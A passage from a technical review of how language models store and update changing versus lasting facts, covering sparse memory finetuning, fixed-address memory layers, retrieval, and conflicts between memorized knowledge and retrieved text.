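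This is the most direct evidence that separating lasting from changing facts in the weights can protect the lasting ones. The system could separate them because its training data included lifespans, which ordinary text lacks.

### Memory layers with selective updates

Other systems give new facts a separate place without recording how long they last. A sparse memory layer replaces or supplements an MLP layer with a very large table of keys and values. An ordinary MLP layer uses many of its values for every token, while a sparse memory layer finds the few keys that best match the input and adds up only their values. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a table of about a million slots in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and each of four heads reads 32 slots per token.

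Training every slot that a new fact reads still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore update only slots that the new text uses unusually often. They score each slot i with a formula borrowed from search engines:

score(i) = (c(i) / C) · log((N + 1) / (n(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the model reads slot i while processing the current batch of text, C is the total number of reads in that batch, N is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text, and n(i) is the number of those background batches in which the model reads slot i. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that accounts for 1 per cent of the current reads scores 0 if the model also reads it in every background batch, and about 0.046 if the model reads it in only nine. For single facts, the researchers trained the 500 highest-scoring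 slots and froze everything else.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 quiz facts one after another, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions. Its NaturalQuestions score fell by 11 per cent with the sparse method, 71 per cent with LoRA and 89 per cent with full fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. Part of the gap comes from the optimizer, since the sparse method used plain gradient descent and the other two used AdamW. One LoRA run with plain gradient descent scored 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, compared with about 0.14 for runs that barely changed the model. However, it scored only 0.58 on the new facts, while the sparse method scored above 0.7. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW.

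A fact is still spread across many slots rather than stored in one of its own. The researchers counted the slots that a question shared with all the paraphrases used to teach its answer, and typically found 100 to 500. A question about the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* shared 169, and the model needed updates to 25 slots before it could answer.

Two studies from 2026 added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trained the model on medical exam questions. The sparse method gained 2.5 points on the exam and lost 0.4 on TriviaQA. LoRA gained 4.6 and lost about 6, and full fine-tuning gained 5.4 and lost 9.3. The sparse method's exam gain was only about half that of the others, so some of its advantage may come from changing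 the model less. This version kept the original MLP layers. When Gupta and colleagues replaced those layers with memory, the TriviaQA score fell by 5 to 8 points.

Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced the original layers, then trained the new ones on general conversations to repair the damage this caused. With sparse updates, the model learned quiz facts faster than with full fine-tuning, and its arithmetic suffered less. The best rule for choosing slots differed between the two sets of facts they taught.

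None of these rules depends on whether a fact is permanent. The formula protects slots that the model often reads when processing ordinary text, but a lasting fact about an obscure player may be in slots that such text hardly ever uses. When the model trains on a report of the player's transfer, those same slots could score highly, and training could overwrite his birthplace.

Sadhukhan, Hong and colleagues (2026) give each memory a fixed address in *STAPLE*. Twelve early layers of a small model each have a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, so a researcher knows exactly which rows a word uses. When the team replaced the rows for "maximum" with those for "minimum", the model picked the smallest of five numbers with a probability of 0.93, although the prompt still asked for the largest. Adding four correct examples to the prompt reversed this, giving the largest number a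 probability of 0.97.

A memory with a fixed address is easy to find and change. But each of these rows is tied to a word rather than a fact, so changing the row for "Ronaldo" would affect answers about both his club and his birthplace. The experiment did not involve facts that change over time.

### Looking up changing facts

Most current products with web search avoid the problem by looking up changing facts when a user asks about them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system adds passages related to the question to the prompt, and the model answers from both the passages and its weights. Updating a fact then means adding or replacing a document, which can't alter lasting facts stored in the weights, such as a person's birthplace. Search greatly improved GPT-5.2's performance on questions about recent news.

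A system with an external store still has to work out which facts are current. Reports of Ronaldo at Real Madrid, Juventus and Al-Nassr all match a question about his club. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also tested a simple store that kept every dated entry and passed the five most similar ones to the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model recalled only 16 to 27 per cent of valid facts, depending on the class, because it answered "Unknown" too often. A larger model would probably read the entries better, but the gap between 53 and 82 per cent for the 122-billion-parameter model shows that size doesn't remove the need to identify which entries are still valid.

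### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Even when the right passage is in the prompt, the model still has to use it over an outdated fact stored in its weights. For example, Argentina were men's football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before the final may have learned only that Argentina were champions, while a retrieved article names Spain.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3 32B, on conflicts between memorized facts and the prompt. Each prompt contained a false claim, such as that London is the capital of Poland, followed by a question about the same fact. On average, the models gave the memorized answer for 30 per cent of the prompts about capitals, 58 per cent about official languages and 7 per cent about company headquarters. Larger models relied more on memory, though how much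 more varied between model families.

A model's tendency to trust retrieved text varies with the prompt, so a developer cannot rely on a single measurement of it. When a coherent passage of about 120 tokens supported the false claim, every model became more likely to follow the claim, by a median of 19 percentage points. Rewording the question could have an even larger effect. In Qwen3 14B, changing from a question-and-answer format to a sentence beginning "Of course" shifted the share of memorized answers by up to 95 points.

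The models gave the memorized answer 7 per cent of the time both for a company's founder, which can't change, and for its headquarters, which can. These results don't suggest that models are more likely to give the memorized answer for lasting facts, but the evidence is weak because many of the smaller models had never learned who the founders were.

The prompts also contained false statements rather than real updates. A model should reject London as the capital of Poland but accept Spain as world champions, and a test that uses only false statements can't measure whether it distinguishes the two cases. Labeling facts as lasting or changing would help, because retrieved text that contradicts a lasting fact is probably wrong or about someone else, while if it contradicts a changing fact, the model's memory is more likely to be out of date.

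### Recognizing when to search

A system that searches only when necessary must first detect that an answer may have changed, even when the question contains no hint such as "current". Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the present year implied by a model's verbs is close to the end of its training text. Relative to that year, an outdated answer still counts as current, so the implied year is little help in deciding when to search.

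The classifier that Pletenev and colleagues trained to separate evergreen from mutable questions could help make this decision, and GPT-4o's choices about when to search correlate with whether an answer can change. A label for the kind of question may be enough for this purpose. If questions about a team's current coach are labeled mutable because coaches change, the system can check the answer without predicting when a particular coach will leave.

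Searching for everything would avoid the decision, but it takes time and can introduce errors about lasting facts. If a model already recalls a birthplace correctly, a search cannot improve the answer, and a wrong page may lead the model to abandon it. In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, a single false sentence was often enough to make a model give up a correct answer.

### The case for keeping changing facts in weights

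Lin and colleagues concede that retrieval is the natural solution for facts today. They argue for updating weights mainly to improve abilities such as coding and reasoning, where a model should learn general lessons from its mistakes and it's unclear what to retrieve. That is a good reason to develop memory layers, but it doesn't justify using them to store changing facts such as a footballer's current club.

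Speed is a better argument for storing facts in the fading columns. They answered a question in 94 milliseconds, however many facts they held, while the managed text store took 360. Storing a fact took between 1.8 and 13.1 seconds in the columns, compared with 2.4 in the text store. Over a user's whole history, the columns needed 14 per cent more computing time. The comparison would be more favourable to the columns for a fact that millions of people ask about and that changes once a year, because the time spent storing it would be spread over far more questions.

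A developer can read, date and delete an entry in an external store without affecting other entries. No method of changing weights yet lets a developer do all three, and editing weights also risks damaging other facts.

Even with a good external store, a model still needs fairly recent weights. Dhingra and colleagues give the example of someone asking which countries the 2020 hurricane season affected. A relevant passage in the store might say only that Iota caused $564 million in damage in Nicaragua. A model trained before Iota was the name of a hurricane could fail to connect the passage with the question, and so miss the answer.
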